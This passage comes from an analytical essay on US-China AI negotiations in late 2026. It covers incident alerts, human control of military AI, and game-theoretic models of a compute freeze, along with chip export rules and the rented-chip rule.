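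Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Trump said in the same period that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

| Subject | Status in late November 2026 | Would it limit compute? |
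|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of serious AI incidents | Agreed in principle, details unclear | No |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | No |
| Human control of military decisions | Spoken understanding, according to Bessent | No |
| Sales of older American chips | US policy unchanged, shipments stopped | Only China's imports, and by American decision |
| Rented American chips | New US rule, which China opposes | Only Chinese companies' access |

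An alert channel would still be worth having. In the example where an open dispute carries a 10% risk of unintended war, halving that risk is worth 0.025 to each side. But it also slightly weakens the incentive to agree on a freeze, because the total saving from a freeze falls from 0.20 to 0.15, leaving less to share and less to spend on monitoring. This effect is small, and officials who learn to handle incidents together may find it easier to negotiate harder issues later.

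The decision to hold the AI talks within the trade negotiations may matter more. The two governments have a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the United States wants to sell China more farm products. Tariff cuts and food add much less to military strength than chips do, so they are better compensation for a limit on compute. So far the two governments have used them only to improve trade relations, and they had not announced a start date for the tariff cuts when the Shenzhen meeting ended. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

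### When each government thinks it is rising

The models assume that both states know which of them is rising, but Washington and Beijing may disagree about that. Trump calls the United States the world leader in AI and was reluctant in September to add safeguards that might endanger its lead. China is protecting a chip industry that it presumably expects to catch up.

Suppose the two countries have an even chance of winning a war today, and each believes its own chance will rise to 0.7 in the next period. A freeze gives each side 0.5 in both periods, for a total of 1.0, but each expects 1.2 from waiting. They can't both be right, since their expected shares of the second period add up to 1.4. Still, each wants an extra 0.2 to sign, and neither sees any reason to give it to the other. If the build-up costs each side 0.1, a freeze saves each only half of what it demands.

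If each government feared that its own odds would fall to 0.3, it would expect only 0.8 from waiting and would gladly sign the same freeze for 1.0. Agreement is therefore much harder between two confident governments than between two worried ones, even if they have exactly the same chips.

Fear of the race itself could give the United States and China more reason to bargain. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. States race because they expect whoever builds it first to gain a decisive military advantage. But if they are right, a rival that is falling behind has reason to attack before the leader finishes. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of what they build. Katzke and Futerman add that winning could concentrate so much power in so few hands that it would endanger the winner's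 own democracy.

Suppose that the race in the example may end in a disaster in which each side loses its whole share of the second period. Each side then prefers a freeze if it puts the chance of disaster above one in seven, even though it still expects to come out ahead if nothing goes wrong. People who worry about AI would not consider that a high number. But the argument would persuade only governments that believe AI will be both decisive and dangerous. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, with "some bad elements". A government that expects AI to strengthen states gradually, like electricity, has no reason to fear the race that much.

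Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious of a freeze on today's stocks of chips, which would fix an American advantage of roughly fourteen to one. If the odds of winning matched each side's share of the chips, China's chance would be held at about 7%. The offer could easily look like an attempt to make the American lead permanent in the name of safety. Limits on single training runs are more even-handed because the same cap, such as 10^24 operations, applies to both countries, but the United States would keep its advantage in running finished models.

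A ratio that let China partly catch up would appeal more to Beijing but be harder to sell in Washington. If the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to companies were all American, Japan's 1922 ratio would allow China about 9.4 million, more than eight times what Epoch AI attributes to it. No official on either side has suggested anything like this, and politics in Washington is moving the other way. Democrats, who gained seats in the midterm elections, have signalled that they will press for stricter export controls when the new Congress meets in January. One House Democrat has called for a pause in advanced AI development, but through American law rather than a treaty.

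### Chips that neither government owns

Companies own most of the chips, and some of those chips are in countries that would not take part in the negotiations. The five countries that BIS singled out in November would bear part of the cost of any limit, since their data centres earn money from Chinese customers. Some may cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which is close to the information inspectors would want first.

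The US government's power over its own companies is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill in Congress to let it regulate such rentals, then issued the November rule without that legislation. A president who promised Beijing to limit American compute would need much broader authority, over companies with far more to lose, and those companies could ask a court to strike the limit down.
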